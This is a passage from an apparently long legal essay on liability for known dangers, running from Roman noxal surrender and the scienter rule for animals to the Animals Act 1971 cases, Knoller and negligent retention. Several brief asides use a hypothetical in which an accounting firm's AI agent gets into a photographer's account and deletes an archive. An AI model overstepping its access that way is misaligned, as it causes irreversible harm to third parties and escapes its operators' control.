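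D'Orazio (2025), in *Obligatio e responsabilità nelle azioni nossali. Dalle XII Tavole alla lex Aquilia*, suggests that surrender may originally have served to limit revenge to the person who did the harm, protecting the rest of the household. He doubts that Gaius's economic reason is the oldest one, because it makes little sense for a free son, who had no market value. It also fits poorly with early slavery, when slaves were rare and expensive and a master would rather pay and keep the slave. Later, after Rome's conquests had brought in many slaves and prices had fallen, it was usually cheaper to give the slave up.

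Surrender made the slave the victim's property. Brtko (2025) notes in *Noxae deditio delikventného otroka v prameňoch rímskeho práva* that the victim could then exploit the slave's labour or take revenge on him. Gaius presented surrender as fairness between two free citizens, but for the slave it meant punishment by the person he had injured.

### What counted as knowing

Under the Twelve Tables, a master's liability did not depend on his state of mind. According to D'Orazio, the lex Aquilia was the first to distinguish the master who knew from the master who did not. Digest 9.4.2 to 9.4.5 sets out the consequences of that distinction.

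Ulpian begins with a slave who kills somebody else's slave. If the master knew, he owes the full damages, because the law treats him as the killer; otherwise he only has to surrender the slave.

Roman jurists disagreed about whether the slave was guilty too when the master knew. Celsus, writing in the early second century, thought he was not guilty under the lex Aquilia. He argued that slaves were expected to disobey a criminal order under the Twelve Tables, but that the later statute excused them because a slave who refused would have been put to death. Ulpian accepted this for a slave who acted on orders, but asked how it could excuse a slave whose master had merely failed to stop him. He sided with Julian, who let the victim bring the noxal claim against a knowing master in addition to a claim for the master's own wrong. Paul added that the victim could collect on only one of the two claims.

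In Digest 9.4.3, Ulpian writes that an owner "knew" of a wrong only if he could have prevented it and did not. Paul applies this to two cases in 9.4.4. In one, a master watches his slave do damage on the far side of a river, against the master's will. In the other, the slave is in the middle of claiming his freedom and ignores his master's orders. Both masters know what is happening, but neither can stop it, so neither "knows" in the legal sense, and both can still surrender the slave.

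Knowledge in this sense requires both awareness and control. A master who was fully aware but powerless to stop the slave could still limit his liability by surrendering him. A separate rule about objects left hanging over a street covers the opposite case. If a slave put something on a projecting roof and his master let it stay there, the master was liable on his own account and could not surrender the slave instead, because he could have taken the object down.

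The timing of ownership also mattered. Paul imagines someone who knows that another man's slave is committing a wrong and later buys the slave. The buyer may still surrender the slave, because he did not own him at the time of the wrong.

#### The sums for one master and for two

Suppose a slave worth 500 denarii burns down a neighbour's granary, and the court puts the loss at 2,000.

| Who owns the slave | What the neighbour gets | What it costs the owners |
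|---|---|---|
| One master, who did not know | The slave, worth 500 | 500 |
| One master, who knew | 2,000 in money | 2,000 |
| Two equal owners, only one of whom knew | 2,000, in money or partly as the slave | 250 for the one who did not know, 1,750 for the one who knew |

The first master could also pay the 2,000 and keep the slave, but he would have little reason to. The second has no choice.

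When a slave has two owners and only one of them knew, Ulpian lets the neighbour sue either (9.4.5), but only the owner who did not know can surrender the slave instead of paying. If the neighbour sues that owner first, he must surrender the whole slave, since half a slave is not enough, and each owner loses a share worth 250. Paul thought it unjust that "the surrender of a worthless slave" should also free the owner who knew. In 9.4.17 he lets the neighbour sue that owner for what is still owed after deducting the slave's value, which here is 1,500.

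If the neighbour first sues the owner who knew, that owner pays 2,000 and the pair keep the slave. He may then ask his partner for a contribution, but only towards the slave's value, so he gets 250 rather than 1,000. Each owner ends up losing the same amount as before. An owner who had ordered the fire would get nothing from his partner. In 9.4.9, which concerns theft, Paul denies a contribution even to an owner who merely knew, because he "deserved the penalty on account of his own act". The partner who knew nothing never loses more than his half of the slave, whoever the neighbour sues first.

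#### The risk of alleging knowledge

A victim who sued for the full amount, claiming that the master knew, risked getting nothing. Paul says in 9.4.4 that if the victim failed to prove knowledge and lost, he could not then claim the slave, because the court had already decided the matter. In the granary example, a neighbour who insists on 2,000 until judgment gives up a fairly safe 500, so on average he gains only if his chance of proving the master's knowledge is better than one in four.

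Paul softened this by letting the victim switch claims during the trial. A victim who had begun with the noxal claim could also try to prove the master's knowledge in the same trial, but he could not sue again for the full sum afterwards. A victim who was unsure whether the master knew might therefore choose the smaller claim, though he had much less reason to do so than if he had been unable to switch.

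### When the culprit is sold, dies or is disowned

An ignorant owner's liability followed the wrongdoer, a rule known as *noxa caput sequitur*. If an ox injured someone in March and its owner sold it in April, the victim sued the buyer. Klausberger points out that this meant the victim did not have to find out who had owned the wrongdoer at the time of the injury. The buyer could often recover the loss from the seller, because the jurists counted a slave as defective if there was an outstanding noxal claim over him. If the master had freed the slave, the victim could sue the former slave himself.

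A master who knew still owed the full sum after he had sold or freed the slave, and even after the slave had died. His heir did not inherit this liability, because the fault was personal. If the master had sold the slave, the victim could sue either him or the buyer. The jurist Pomponius held that a victim who sued the buyer could no longer sue the seller, so he might end up with a slave worth 500 when he could have recovered 2,000 from the seller.

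In Roman law, the claim that followed an animal to its new owner concerned harm the animal had already done. A buyer became liable for the March injury, but that injury did not increase his liability for the next one. The Romans therefore did not need to decide, as the rabbis did, whether an ox's record of goring still counts after it changes owners.

The claim over an animal lapsed if the animal died before joinder of issue, the formal step that fixed the dispute for trial. The owner then had nothing to surrender and owed nothing. Ulpian is less clear about an animal that died during the trial. Klausberger infers that the case went on and the owner had to pay in full. This would make sense once surrender had become a benefit to the owner, because he should bear the risk of losing it. If another person killed the animal during the trial, Ulpian let the owner either pay the damages or transfer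 to the victim his own claim against the killer.

An owner could also lose the right of surrender by lying. If he said in court that the animal wasn't his and the victim proved that it was, he had to pay the entire amount. When a master denied having a slave in his power, the praetor, the magistrate who oversaw civil suits, gave the victim a choice. The victim could make the master swear that the denial was true and that he had not got rid of the slave by fraud, or could sue for the full sum and try to prove the denial false. A master who couldn't produce a slave because the slave had run away was safe, unless he had told the slave to run.

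An ignorant master who made a false denial therefore lost as much as one who had known. In the granary case, the denial raised his loss from 500 to 2,000, although he had nothing to do with the fire.

### The ox accustomed to butt

The Roman master's knowledge concerned one particular act, such as a slave setting fire to a granary, whereas the warning about a goring ox concerned a habit. Ulpian's examples of ordinary cases for the animal action were a horse with the habit of kicking and an ox "accustomed to butt". The owner of either could hand the animal over and pay nothing more.

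Klausberger finds it odd that Ulpian mentioned the animals' habits, since a single kick from a previously gentle horse would have illustrated the rule just as well. He suggests that Ulpian was anticipating an objection. The claim required the animal to have acted against its nature, so the owner of an ox that habitually gored might have argued that goring was natural for it. It would have been unfair to deny the victim a claim because the owner kept a dangerous animal. If he is right, Ulpian mentioned the habits only to stop owners from using them to defeat the claim.

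The supplier's letter to the accounting firm described a habit, so it would not have counted as knowledge in this sense either. The firm would have been in the knowing master's position only if somebody there knew the agent was getting into the photographer's account and left it running when they could have stopped it.

#### Habit as evidence of fault

A slave's habit of wrongdoing could still make the master liable under the lex Aquilia, which held people responsible for their own carelessness, however slight. The clearest text is Digest 9.2.27.11, where Ulpian reports the opinion of the first-century jurist Proculus on a tenant whose slaves burn down the farmhouse he rents. If the tenant was not negligent, he can surrender the slaves. But if his slaves were in the habit of committing crimes, he is himself liable for wrongful damage, for "having slaves of this kind". Proculus applied the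 same rule to lodgers, and Ulpian approved.

The tenant in this case need not have known about the fire. His fault was keeping dangerous slaves on someone else's property, which is much closer to the reasoning behind the warned ox. He apparently also loses the option of surrender, since Ulpian limits it to tenants who were not negligent. The text does not require a formal warning or a set number of earlier crimes.

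In other cases under the lex Aquilia, a person could be liable for a danger he did not know about but should have. Gaius thought a mule driver liable if he was too weak to hold his mules, because nobody should take on work that "he knows, or ought to know" will endanger others. When a tenant's slave fell asleep at a furnace and the house burned down, another jurist, Neratius, held the tenant liable under the lease if he had chosen his staff carelessly. By the same reasoning, an owner who failed to notice a slave's obvious record could presumably be at fault, even though the noxal rules would have treated him as ignorant.

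It is less certain that the owner of a known gorer would have lost the right to surrender it. A person's fault normally displaced the animal action, which implies that a careless owner owed full damages under the lex Aquilia, but a case in Paul suggests otherwise. A man runs into a shop to escape a magistrate and is bitten by a fierce dog. Some jurists denied him a claim but would have allowed one if the dog had been loose. Klausberger thinks they held the man's carelessness against him, and that the owner's worse carelessness in leaving the dog untied would have outweighed it. Yet the claim would still have been the animal action, which let the owner surrender the dog. The jurists may not have worked out how the two claims fitted together when the careless person was also the owner.

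Klausberger finds it surprising that the laws of Eshnunna and Hammurabi, more than a thousand years older than the Twelve Tables, relied more on fault than the Roman action did. A Babylonian owner at fault for a death caused by his ox owed a fixed sum, whatever the ox was worth. A Roman victim could recover something without showing that anyone had done wrong, but often received little.

### A worthless culprit and a large loss

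In the granary example, the neighbour of an ignorant master must bear 1,500 of his 2,000 loss himself. If the slave is old or ill and worth only 50, the neighbour bears 1,950. Klausberger notes that the cap did nothing for an owner whose valuable animal had caused little damage, and gave a victim far too little when a nearly worthless animal had caused a lot. In his judgment, Roman law put the owner's interests above the victim's. Any rule that let the accounting firm hand over its $3,000 agent for a $40,000 loss would likewise leave the victim $37,000 short.

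The cap applied once, however many people the slave had wronged. Ulpian held that the slave went to whichever victim got judgment first and that the later judgments would not be enforced. If a slave worth 500 had burned three neighbours' granaries, causing 2,000 in damage to each, one neighbour would have received the slave and the other two nothing.

The cap on an owner's liability did not always rise with the number of slaves involved. When several slaves of one master stole together, the victim could recover only what a single free thief would have had to pay. Gaius favoured the same limit for damage, reasoning that an owner should not lose all his slaves over one offence. The first-century jurists Sabinus and Cassius counted the value of any slaves the master surrendered towards the amount the victim could recover.

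Roman law did drop surrender for dangerous animals. The ordinary animal action did not apply to wild beasts, and Ulpian pointed out that an escaped bear no longer had an owner to sue. But a separate edict made the keeper of a dangerous animal liable without fault and did not let the keeper hand over the animal instead of paying. According to Klausberger, the edict did this because the person who kept a beast for a hunt or a public show was in the best position to contain it and often earned a good deal from it.

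From the Middle Ages, English law made an animal or object that caused a person's death forfeit to the Crown as a deodand, from the Latin for a thing to be given to God. In practice the owner usually paid its value, which a coroner's jury set. As with noxal surrender, the rule applied whether or not the owner had known of any danger. But the money went to the Crown, or to a lord with the right to collect it, and the dead person's family had no claim to it. Juries often named token sums until people began dying on the early railways, when some juries put large deodands on locomotives. In 1846 Parliament abolished the deodand and passed the Fatal Accidents Act, which allowed families to sue a person whose wrongful act, neglect or default had caused the death.

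## The common-law rule for animals known to be dangerous

In *May v Burdett* (1846), English judges held that a person who keeps an animal he knows to be dangerous is liable if it injures someone, and that the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. A monkey had bitten a woman, and she and her husband sued its owner. They alleged that he knew the monkey was in the habit of attacking people, but not that he had been careless in securing it. The judges rejected his lawyers' argument that the claim required carelessness, because the wrong lay in keeping the animal after learning that it was dangerous.

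Lawyers call this the scienter rule, from the Latin for "knowingly". A keeper is strictly liable for harm that results from an animal's dangerous propensity if the keeper knew of that propensity, and otherwise owes nothing under the rule. The knowledge can come from any source. Rabbinic law, by contrast, made the owner of a tam pay half damages and required witnesses before a court treated an owner as forewarned.

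The keeper of a wild animal is liable for the harm it does, whether or not he knew it was dangerous. In *Filburn v People's Palace* (1890), an elephant attacked a man. The jury found that the exhibitors did not know it was dangerous, but the Court of Appeal held them liable because elephants were neither harmless by nature nor domesticated in England. In a 1957 case, a small dog frightened a circus elephant, which knocked down a booth and injured a woman inside. The judge thought this elephant no more dangerous than a cow, but the circus still had to pay because liability depended only on the habits of the species. The common law has no equivalent of Rabbi Elazar's exception for tame lions and bears.

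American law has the same two classes, which appear in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (sections 22 and 23), an influential summary of the common law by the American Law Institute. An animal is wild if it belongs to a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained. The owner of a wild animal is strictly liable for the physical harm it causes. The owner of any other animal is strictly liable only if he "knows or has reason to know" that it has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category, and only if the harm results from those tendencies.

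Even for a wild animal, strict liability may cover only harm that comes from what makes the animal dangerous. The jury instructions in Illinois Courts' *Animals* require the harm to result from a propensity that is characteristic of such an animal or that the keeper had reason to know about. A visitor who trips over a sleeping tiger in the dark would presumably have to prove negligence.

Simmons (2009) found that the previous Restatement gave only one reason for strict liability for wild animals: that their keeper "has created a danger not normal to the locality". In 1967 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, reasoned that someone who knowingly keeps a savage Alsatian creates as much of a special risk as someone who keeps a tiger (the passage appears in the Court of Appeal's *Ford v Seymour-Williams*, 2021). It said the Alsatian may be worse for the victim,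 because it is "a wolf in sheep's clothing" and only the keeper knows to be careful. The Commission also thought that the keeper could insure against the risk more conveniently than the people the animal might hurt.

The rule for domestic animals depends on what is normal for the kind, so the result can depend on how broadly a court defines the kind. Rams, for example, are more dangerous than sheep in general. The Third Restatement suggested that courts might one day consider particular genders of a species separately, and a man suing over a ram asked the Washington Court of Appeals to do so in *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015). The court refused because it thought negligence law already required more care with a more dangerous animal, according to Lexplug's case summary, *Jay H. Rhodes v. Rodney MacHugh*. To hold the owner strictly liable, the victim had to show that the owner knew of a danger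 particular to that ram.

### What proves that a keeper knew

The New York Court of Appeals' *Flanders v Goodfellow* (2025) shows how much can count as evidence. In December 2018, Rebecca Flanders, a postal carrier, was handing a package to Stephen Goodfellow on his porch when his 70-pound dog slipped past him and bit her shoulder. The bite tore a muscle, and she needed several operations. Goodfellow testified that the dog had never growled or shown its teeth in front of him and that he had received no complaints about it.

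Two other postal workers remembered the dog differently. They said that over several years it had snarled at them, slammed into the windows and tried to bite them through the glass, making so much noise that anyone at home would have known. One had never reported it because the horseshoe driveway let him get away quickly.

The lower courts dismissed the claim because neither worker could show that the owners had been at home at the time. The New York Court of Appeals reinstated it because New York law requires only that the owner should have known, and a jury could disbelieve the Goodfellows. The court also noted that the dog had fought with another dog at its trainer's, and that the family did not let strangers into the house but had not said whether the dog was the reason.

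Precautions are ambiguous evidence that an owner knew an animal was dangerous. In *Collier v Zambito* (2004), another New York case, the owners used to shut their dog in the kitchen when they had visitors. The court did not treat this as proof of knowledge, because they did it to stop the dog barking at guests, not because they feared it would hurt anyone. An owner may put up a "beware of the dog" notice because he fears the dog, or only to deter burglars. In an English case from 1985, a young hunting horse kicked another rider and broke her leg. Its rider had tied a red patch to its tail to keep people back, but the trial judge still found that the rider did not know of any tendency to kick. Lady Justice Hale later remarked, in the Court of Appeal's decision in *Mirvahedy v Henley & Anor* (2001), that some might find this surprising.

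Under the *Animals Act 1971*, which replaced the scienter rule in England and Wales, a keeper is treated as knowing whatever an employee knew while in charge of the animal. A keeper who heads a household is also treated as knowing what a child under 16 in that household knew, if the child is a keeper of the animal too. In *Ford*, the injured person was the groom who looked after the horse, and both sides agreed that her employer had to be treated as knowing what she knew. If a bookkeeper at the stables had seen the horse misbehave but never had charge of it, the bookkeeper's knowledge would not have counted.

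#### Why "one free bite" is misleading

People often call the scienter rule the "one free bite" rule, as LawShelf does in its course on torts, but in New York a case can reach a jury without an earlier bite. Evidence that the dog was known to growl, snap or bare its teeth can be enough. A vicious propensity includes any behavior that shows a tendency to put others at risk, so a dog that knocks people over out of affection could qualify.

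An earlier bite doesn't always prove that the keeper knew the animal was dangerous. The keeper may never have heard about it, the victim may have provoked it, or it may show a different danger. In *Osborne v Chocqueel* (1896), the owner knew that his dog had bitten a goat, but English judges held that this did not prove he knew it would bite a person. Rav Pappa would have agreed with them, but Rav Zevid would not. Later judges were less strict where one danger naturally leads to another. In *Smith v Ainger* (1990), a dog known to attack other dogs injured another dog's owner while attacking that dog, and the Court of Appeal treated this as the kind of harm the dog was likely to cause.

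### The Animals Act 1971

Parliament meant the 1971 Act to simplify the law. Section 2(1) keeps the strict rule for wild animals but applies it to any "dangerous species", which must meet two conditions. First, the species is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands. Second, its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained, or any damage they cause is likely to be severe. A tiger meets both conditions. A horse can do severe damage, but it is commonly domesticated, so it falls under section 2(2), which has three requirements.

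Under paragraph (a), the damage must be of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal did cause it. Judges now read "likely" as "reasonably to be expected", which is less than probable but more than merely possible. Whether damage meets this test still depends on how specifically the accident is described. As Lord Justice Lewison said in a 2012 case, severe injury may be likely if a rearing horse throws its rider onto a hard surface and lands on top, but not if someone falls off a horse. In *Boyd v Hughes* (2025), published by The National Archives, a professional rider fell from a cantering racehorse onto two feet of shredded carpet. An expert testified that most such falls do not cause severe injury, and the claim failed under both parts of paragraph (a), according to LexisNexis' *Animals Act 1971*.

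Paragraph (b) requires the danger to come from characteristics that are not normal for the species, or are not normal "except at particular times or in particular circumstances". One judge called these permanent and temporary characteristics. A horse named Lord Justice, which injured a groom while being loaded into a trailer, had a permanent one because it was generally nervous and temperamental, as its handlers knew. A bitch that bites strangers only when she has pups has a temporary one. Lord Nicholls, in a passage reproduced in *Mirvahedy v Henley and another*, gave the example of a cow that stumbles and falls on someone. The injury is likely to be severe, so paragraph (a) is satisfied, but paragraph (b) may not be, because a cow's weight is normal for the species at all times.

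Paragraph (c) requires that the keeper, or another person whose knowledge counts, knew of those characteristics. It does not mention what the keeper should have known. The Goodfellows' defence might therefore have fared better in England than it did in New York.

The Act also has defences that don't depend on knowledge. A keeper is not liable if the victim was wholly at fault or voluntarily accepted the risk, though an employee does not accept a risk merely because it comes with the job. A separate defence covers injuries to trespassers. In *Cummings v Granger* (1977), an Alsatian guarding a scrap yard at night attacked a woman who had gone in. The judges thought the dog met all three requirements, but she lost because she had trespassed and accepted the risk.

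#### Horses that bolted as any horse would

In August 1996, Hossein Mirvahedy was driving home in Devon when a frightened horse ran into his car and seriously injured him. The horse and two others had escaped from Andrew and Susan Henley's field after something terrified them, though nobody found out what. They had broken through an electric fence and a second fence behind it, then run along a track and a minor road to the dual carriageway. The trial judge found the fencing adequate, so the Henleys had not been negligent, and Mirvahedy could win only under section 2(2) of the Animals Act 1971.

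By the time *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003) reached the House of Lords, then the highest court, nobody disputed paragraphs (a) and (c). A horse on a fast road can do terrible damage, and the Henleys knew that horses bolt when they are frightened enough. But these horses had done what any horse would have done, so the judges had to decide whether behavior can satisfy paragraph (b) when it is normal for horses in a panic but unusual most of the time.

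Earlier judges had disagreed about this. In the 1985 case about the hunting horse, Lord Justice Lloyd saw no sense in making a keeper liable for an animal behaving "in a perfectly normal way" for its species in the circumstances. He thought the words about particular times were there only to stop the keeper of a horse that kicked constantly from arguing that this was normal because all horses kick sometimes. On this reading, the Henleys owed nothing. In *Cummings*, however, the judges treated the Alsatian as a typical guard dog and still found paragraph (b) satisfied, because Alsatians do not normally attack people except in situations like that one. The Henleys would then have to pay in full, even though their fence was good.

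Lady Justice Hale chose the second reading in the Court of Appeal, partly because of what the law's designers had intended. The Law Commission had written that the keeper of a bitch with a litter should be strictly liable if he knows she is prone to bite strangers, even if all bitches are like that at such a time. Two Lord Chancellors had told Parliament much the same. She also decided that the Henleys did not need to know their horses were frightened on the night to be liable. Knowing how horses behave in a panic was enough to make an owner more watchful and to give him a reason to insure.

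The House of Lords agreed by three votes (Lords Nicholls, Hobhouse and Walker) to two (Lords Slynn and Scott). Lord Nicholls acknowledged policy arguments on both sides. Perhaps a person who chooses to keep an animal he knows to be dangerous in some circumstances should bear the risk. But horses are a common part of country life, and perhaps everyone should accept the ordinary risks they bring unless the keeper was careless. He thought Parliament had already made this choice and the judges only had to interpret its words.

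#### How later judges limited the decision

After *Mirvahedy*, a keeper could be liable without knowing anything bad about the individual animal. In *Welsh v Stokes* (2007), a trainee was riding a "sensible" horse with no history of misbehavior when it reared and fell on her. Her employer was liable because he knew that horses in general rear in such circumstances. By that reasoning, the supplier's letter to the accounting firm would count even if the firm's own agent had never misbehaved before it deleted the archive.

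This weakens the distinction between owners who have had notice and those who haven't, since nearly everyone who keeps horses knows that they bolt. It may also favour novices. Susan Henley agreed at the trial that, as an experienced horsewoman, she knew how frightened horses behave, but someone who had bought a pony the week before might honestly have denied knowing this.

Judges have since limited the kinds of circumstances that count. In *Freeman v Higher Park Farm* (2008), a horse bucked as it broke into a canter, and the claim failed because there was no evidence that horses generally buck at times that can be "described and predicted". The most important limit came in *Ford v Seymour-Williams*. Lisa Ford was riding with a hunt in 2018 when her horse, Tommy, stopped, reared and fell on top of her. Tommy died a few minutes later. He had reared before and once thrown her. Her employer accepted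 that he would have been liable if the horse had reared out of disobedience.

But the trial judge found that Tommy had probably suffered heart failure. The equestrian experts had never known an internal injury to make a horse rear, and Ford's employer had no special knowledge that it could. The Court of Appeal therefore rejected Ford's claim. A keeper must know that the particular trigger can make a horse rear, not just that horses rear. Tommy's earlier rearing was irrelevant because it had a different cause.

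Ford's barrister objected that a victim who finds out more about the cause of an accident now has less chance of winning. Lady Justice Carr answered that each case depends on its evidence, which is true but does not really meet the objection. The Henleys were liable because fear makes horses bolt, although nobody knew what had frightened the horses. Ford could have argued similarly that pain or panic makes horses rear, but the judges treated these as reactions to the heart failure, which they regarded as the real trigger. The outcome depends largely on how far back a court traces the causes, and section 2(2) does not specify this.

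A victim can also lose because too little is known about why the animal acted as it did. The racehorse in *Boyd* stepped three or four feet sideways and back again for no visible reason. Both experts thought it had probably perceived a threat. The judge thought it might equally have disliked a patch of the surface, and held that the rider had not proved her case. In *Schoultz v Ball* (2022), the owner of a horse that collided with a taxi on another main road was not liable because the judge did not find that the horse's temporary characteristics had made the damage likely, according to New Law Journal's *Law digests* (2022).

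The government consulted on changing the Act in 2009, and two Bills also proposed reforms, but neither the consultation nor the Bills changed the law (Mulheron, *Liability for Animals*, 2016). In *O'Connell v Ministry of Defence* (2025), the judge still complained that the Act was obscure, a remark that Deka Chambers' *Case Note* (2025) describes as routine by now.

### Recovery without proof of knowledge

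Proving what an owner knew about a dog is difficult, and many American legislatures have stopped requiring it. California's dog-bite statute makes an owner liable for a bite in a public place, or to a person lawfully on private property, regardless of whether the dog had been vicious before or what the owner knew. The statute covers only bites, so someone whom a dog knocks off a bicycle must still prove that the owner knew the dog was dangerous or was negligent. The South Carolina Bar (2019) describes a good deal of variation among states. Some statutes still require the victim to show that the owner knew of an abnormal danger, while in South Carolina judges abandoned the "one free bite" rule by expanding the common law. England made a smaller exception in section 3 of the Animals Act, which makes the keeper of a dog that kills or injures livestock liable without proof of what the keeper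 knew.

Where a victim cannot rely on such a statute, the usual alternative is negligence, but New York ruled that out in 2006 in *Bard v Jahnke*. A carpenter was repairing cow mattresses in a dairy barn when a breeding bull, which the farmer allowed to roam there, charged him and slammed him repeatedly into the pipes of a stall. Nobody had warned him about the bull. But according to animallaw.info's *Bard v. Jahnke*, no bull on any farm the farmer had owned or worked on had ever acted aggressively toward a person or another farm animal, so the carpenter could not show that the farmer knew this one was dangerous. He argued instead that breeding bulls are dangerous as a class and that a careful farmer would have tied the bull up or warned him. The court refused to consider negligence. An owner who did not know, and had no reason to know, of an animal's vicious propensity was not liable, however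 careless he had been.

The New York Court of Appeals overruled the rule in Flanders v. Goodfellow, a suit over the Goodfellows' dog, relying mainly on the rule's effect on owners' incentives. It reasoned that owners who are liable only for dangers they know about or should have known about have "little reason to familiarize themselves" with how their animals might hurt someone, or to take precautions. The rule also made New York unusual. By 2015, 36 other states expressly allowed negligence claims for injuries by animals, and none of the rest had expressly rejected them.

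The judges also thought *Bard* had failed as a clear rule. Within seven years, the court made an exception for farm animals that stray, after a driver hit a cow that had crossed a neglected fence onto the road. Two years later it refused to extend the exception to dogs. In 2020 it allowed negligence claims against veterinary clinics, because they have enough expertise to anticipate aggressive behavior and do not need the protection of a notice requirement. Lower courts applied the rule reluctantly. One had to reject a claim by a person struck by a metal bicycle rack that a dog had dragged into a busy street, and called the result "most unsatisfactory". A dissenting judge in *Bard* had asked why a person should be liable for negligence in managing a car or a child but not a horse or a bull, and nobody had found a good answer.

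A victim in New York can now sue for strict liability, negligence, or both. Flanders can argue that the Goodfellows are strictly liable for the bite because they should have known the dog was dangerous. She can also argue that Stephen Goodfellow was careless in opening the door with a large dog loose behind him, which may be true even if he had no idea that it would bite. The judges sent both claims back to the trial court without deciding either. Notice of the danger still matters under the new rule because an owner who has it is liable even if he took reasonable care.

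### Official warnings and criminal liability

Governments can also make sure that an owner knows an animal is dangerous. Under California's Food and Agricultural Code, animal-control officers or the police can ask a court to declare a dog "potentially dangerous". One ground is that the dog, unprovoked and off its owner's property, has twice within 36 months forced someone to take defensive action to avoid injury, even if it bit no one. The owner receives notice and can contest the evidence at a hearing.

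If the court makes the declaration, the owner must keep the dog indoors or in a yard it cannot escape and children cannot enter. Outside, a responsible adult must control it on a substantial leash. The owner must tell the authorities if the dog dies, moves away or changes hands. After 36 months without another incident, the dog comes off the list. If it offends again after the owner has heard of the declaration, or if the owner breaks the rules, a court can declare it "vicious". The court can then have the dog destroyed if releasing it would be a significant threat to the public, and can ban the owner from keeping any dog for up to three years. This is the closest modern equivalent of the rabbinic procedure, but it requires two incidents instead of three and a much longer wait before the animal loses its status.

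An owner who knows that an animal is dangerous can also go to prison. In California, the owner of a mischievous animal who knows its propensities commits a crime by letting it run loose or keeping it without ordinary care, if it then kills someone who took all the precautions that the circumstances allowed. Murder requires awareness of a more serious danger, as the Supreme Court of California explained in *People v. Knoller* (2007).

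Marjorie Knoller and her husband Robert Noel, both lawyers, kept two Presa Canario dogs in a sixth-floor apartment in San Francisco. Bane weighed 150 pounds and Hera 130 when the couple took charge of them. The previous keeper had told Knoller that the dogs had killed sheep and that Hera should be shot. A veterinarian wrote to Knoller that the dogs were untrained and "would be a liability in any household". In the months before the fatal attack, the dogs threatened people or other dogs, or were out of control, about 30 times. When Hera bit a neighbour, Noel replied, "Um, interesting." Knoller admitted in a letter that she wasn't strong enough to handle Bane.

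On 26 January 2001 Knoller took her dog Bane out through the building without a muzzle, and the dog killed Diane Whipple, who lived across the lobby. One of the dogs had bitten Whipple on the hand the month before. A jury convicted both owners of involuntary manslaughter and of keeping a mischievous animal that killed someone. It also convicted Knoller of second-degree murder.

The judges who reviewed the murder conviction disagreed about what Knoller had to know to be guilty. The trial judge had no doubt that both owners knew the dogs would badly hurt somebody one day. But he thought murder required Knoller to know that death was highly probable, and he believed her when she said she had no idea Bane could do such a thing. He ordered a new trial on that charge. The state's Court of Appeal thought it was enough that she knew of a risk of serious injury. The state Supreme Court rejected both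 tests. It held that Knoller had to know her conduct endangered someone's life and consciously disregard that danger, but did not have to think a death was probable. The case went back to the trial court, where a different judge reinstated the murder conviction in 2008 and sentenced her to 15 years to life.

The first trial judge had thought Noel more to blame than his wife, Knoller, because he knew she couldn't control the dogs and left her alone with them. The Supreme Court of California considered it reasonable to charge only Knoller with murder, since the immediate cause of the death was her decision to take the dog Bane into the hallway when she knew that he was dangerous and that she couldn't hold him. Roman law treated a master who knew what his slave was doing but could not stop him as if he did not know. But Knoller's inability to hold Bane counted against her, because she knew about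 it before she opened the door.

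## Known dangers in employees, children and products

An employer that keeps an employee on after learning that he is dangerous can be liable for violence he commits off duty and away from work. In *Yunker v. Honeywell* (1993), a Minnesota case, Randy Landin worked for Honeywell until 1979, when he went to prison for strangling a colleague. Honeywell rehired him as a custodian in 1984. Over the next four years he sexually harassed women at work and threatened to kill another employee, and Honeywell twice moved him to a different site after confrontations. In 1988 he began threatening Kathleen Nesser, a member of his crew who had turned down his romantic interest. She asked her supervisor for help and a transfer, then found a death threat scratched on her locker. Landin stopped coming to work and resigned. Eight days after Honeywell accepted his resignation, he shot and killed Nesser in her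 driveway.

Honeywell could not be held vicariously liable, because vicarious liability covers only wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Claims for negligent hiring and negligent retention are based on the employer's own negligence. A hiring claim concerns what the employer knew or should have found out when it hired the person, while a retention claim concerns what it learned later and whether it then investigated, reassigned or dismissed the employee.

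The Minnesota Court of Appeals rejected the hiring claim, even though Honeywell knew that Landin had killed a colleague. His job involved no contact with the public and little with other staff, and the judges did not want to treat everyone with a serious conviction as inherently dangerous. But they allowed the retention claim, because his threats and harassment after 1984 were new evidence of what he might do to a co-worker. The judges' concern about second chances for former prisoners doesn't apply easily to dogs or software.

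The known trait has to be relevant to both the harm and the job. In *Ponticas v. K.M.S. Investments* (1983), the manager of an apartment complex used his passkey to enter a tenant's home and rape her. He had convictions for armed robbery and burglary, which his employer had not discovered. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the employer. It did not require every employer to check criminal records, but it expected more inquiry about someone who would hold the keys to people's homes. A record of careless driving alone would not have made the rape foreseeable.

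Unlike the keeper of a dog known to bite, Honeywell could still defend itself at trial by showing that it had responded sensibly to what it knew.

### Parents who know of a child's habit

Under section 316 of the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, parents must take reasonable care to control a child if they know or have reason to know that they can, and if they know or should know that control is necessary. The Roman master watching his slave from across a river would have escaped liability under this rule because he could not control the slave.

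In *Ellis v. D'Angelo* (1953), a babysitter alleged that a four-year-old boy had knocked her to the floor and broken bones in her arms, and that his parents knew he habitually attacked people but had not told her. A California appeals court let her sue the parents for failing to warn her. The parents probably could not have broken the boy's habit before she arrived that evening, but a warning would have let her decide whether to take the job.

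Knowing that a teenager is troubled is usually not enough to make a parent liable. In *Moore v. Crumpton* (1982), a 17-year-old broke into a woman's house and raped her. His father knew about his drug use and other problems, but the North Carolina Supreme Court held that he had no reason to expect a rape.

Many states also have statutes that make parents pay for a child's deliberate damage up to a modest ceiling, whether or not they had notice. A parent might owe a few thousand dollars without having known anything, but the whole loss if they knew of the child's habit of causing damage and did nothing. Noxal surrender worked much the same way, with the slave's value as the ceiling.

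### What a manufacturer must do after the sale

A manufacturer can learn of a danger after it has sold thousands of units. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), the company had discovered that the power brakes on its 1953 Buicks could fail. It told its dealers to repair any affected car brought in, but it did not tell the owners. One owner took his car to a dealer after its brakes failed. A mechanic there forgot about the brakes and drove the car into a colleague, crushing his leg. The Michigan Supreme Court held that General Motors should have warned owners promptly once it knew of a hidden defect that endangered lives.

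The later *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* would require a warning after sale only where a reasonable seller would give one. That depends on four things:

- The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the people to warn, and can assume they don't know of the risk.
- The warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
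- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

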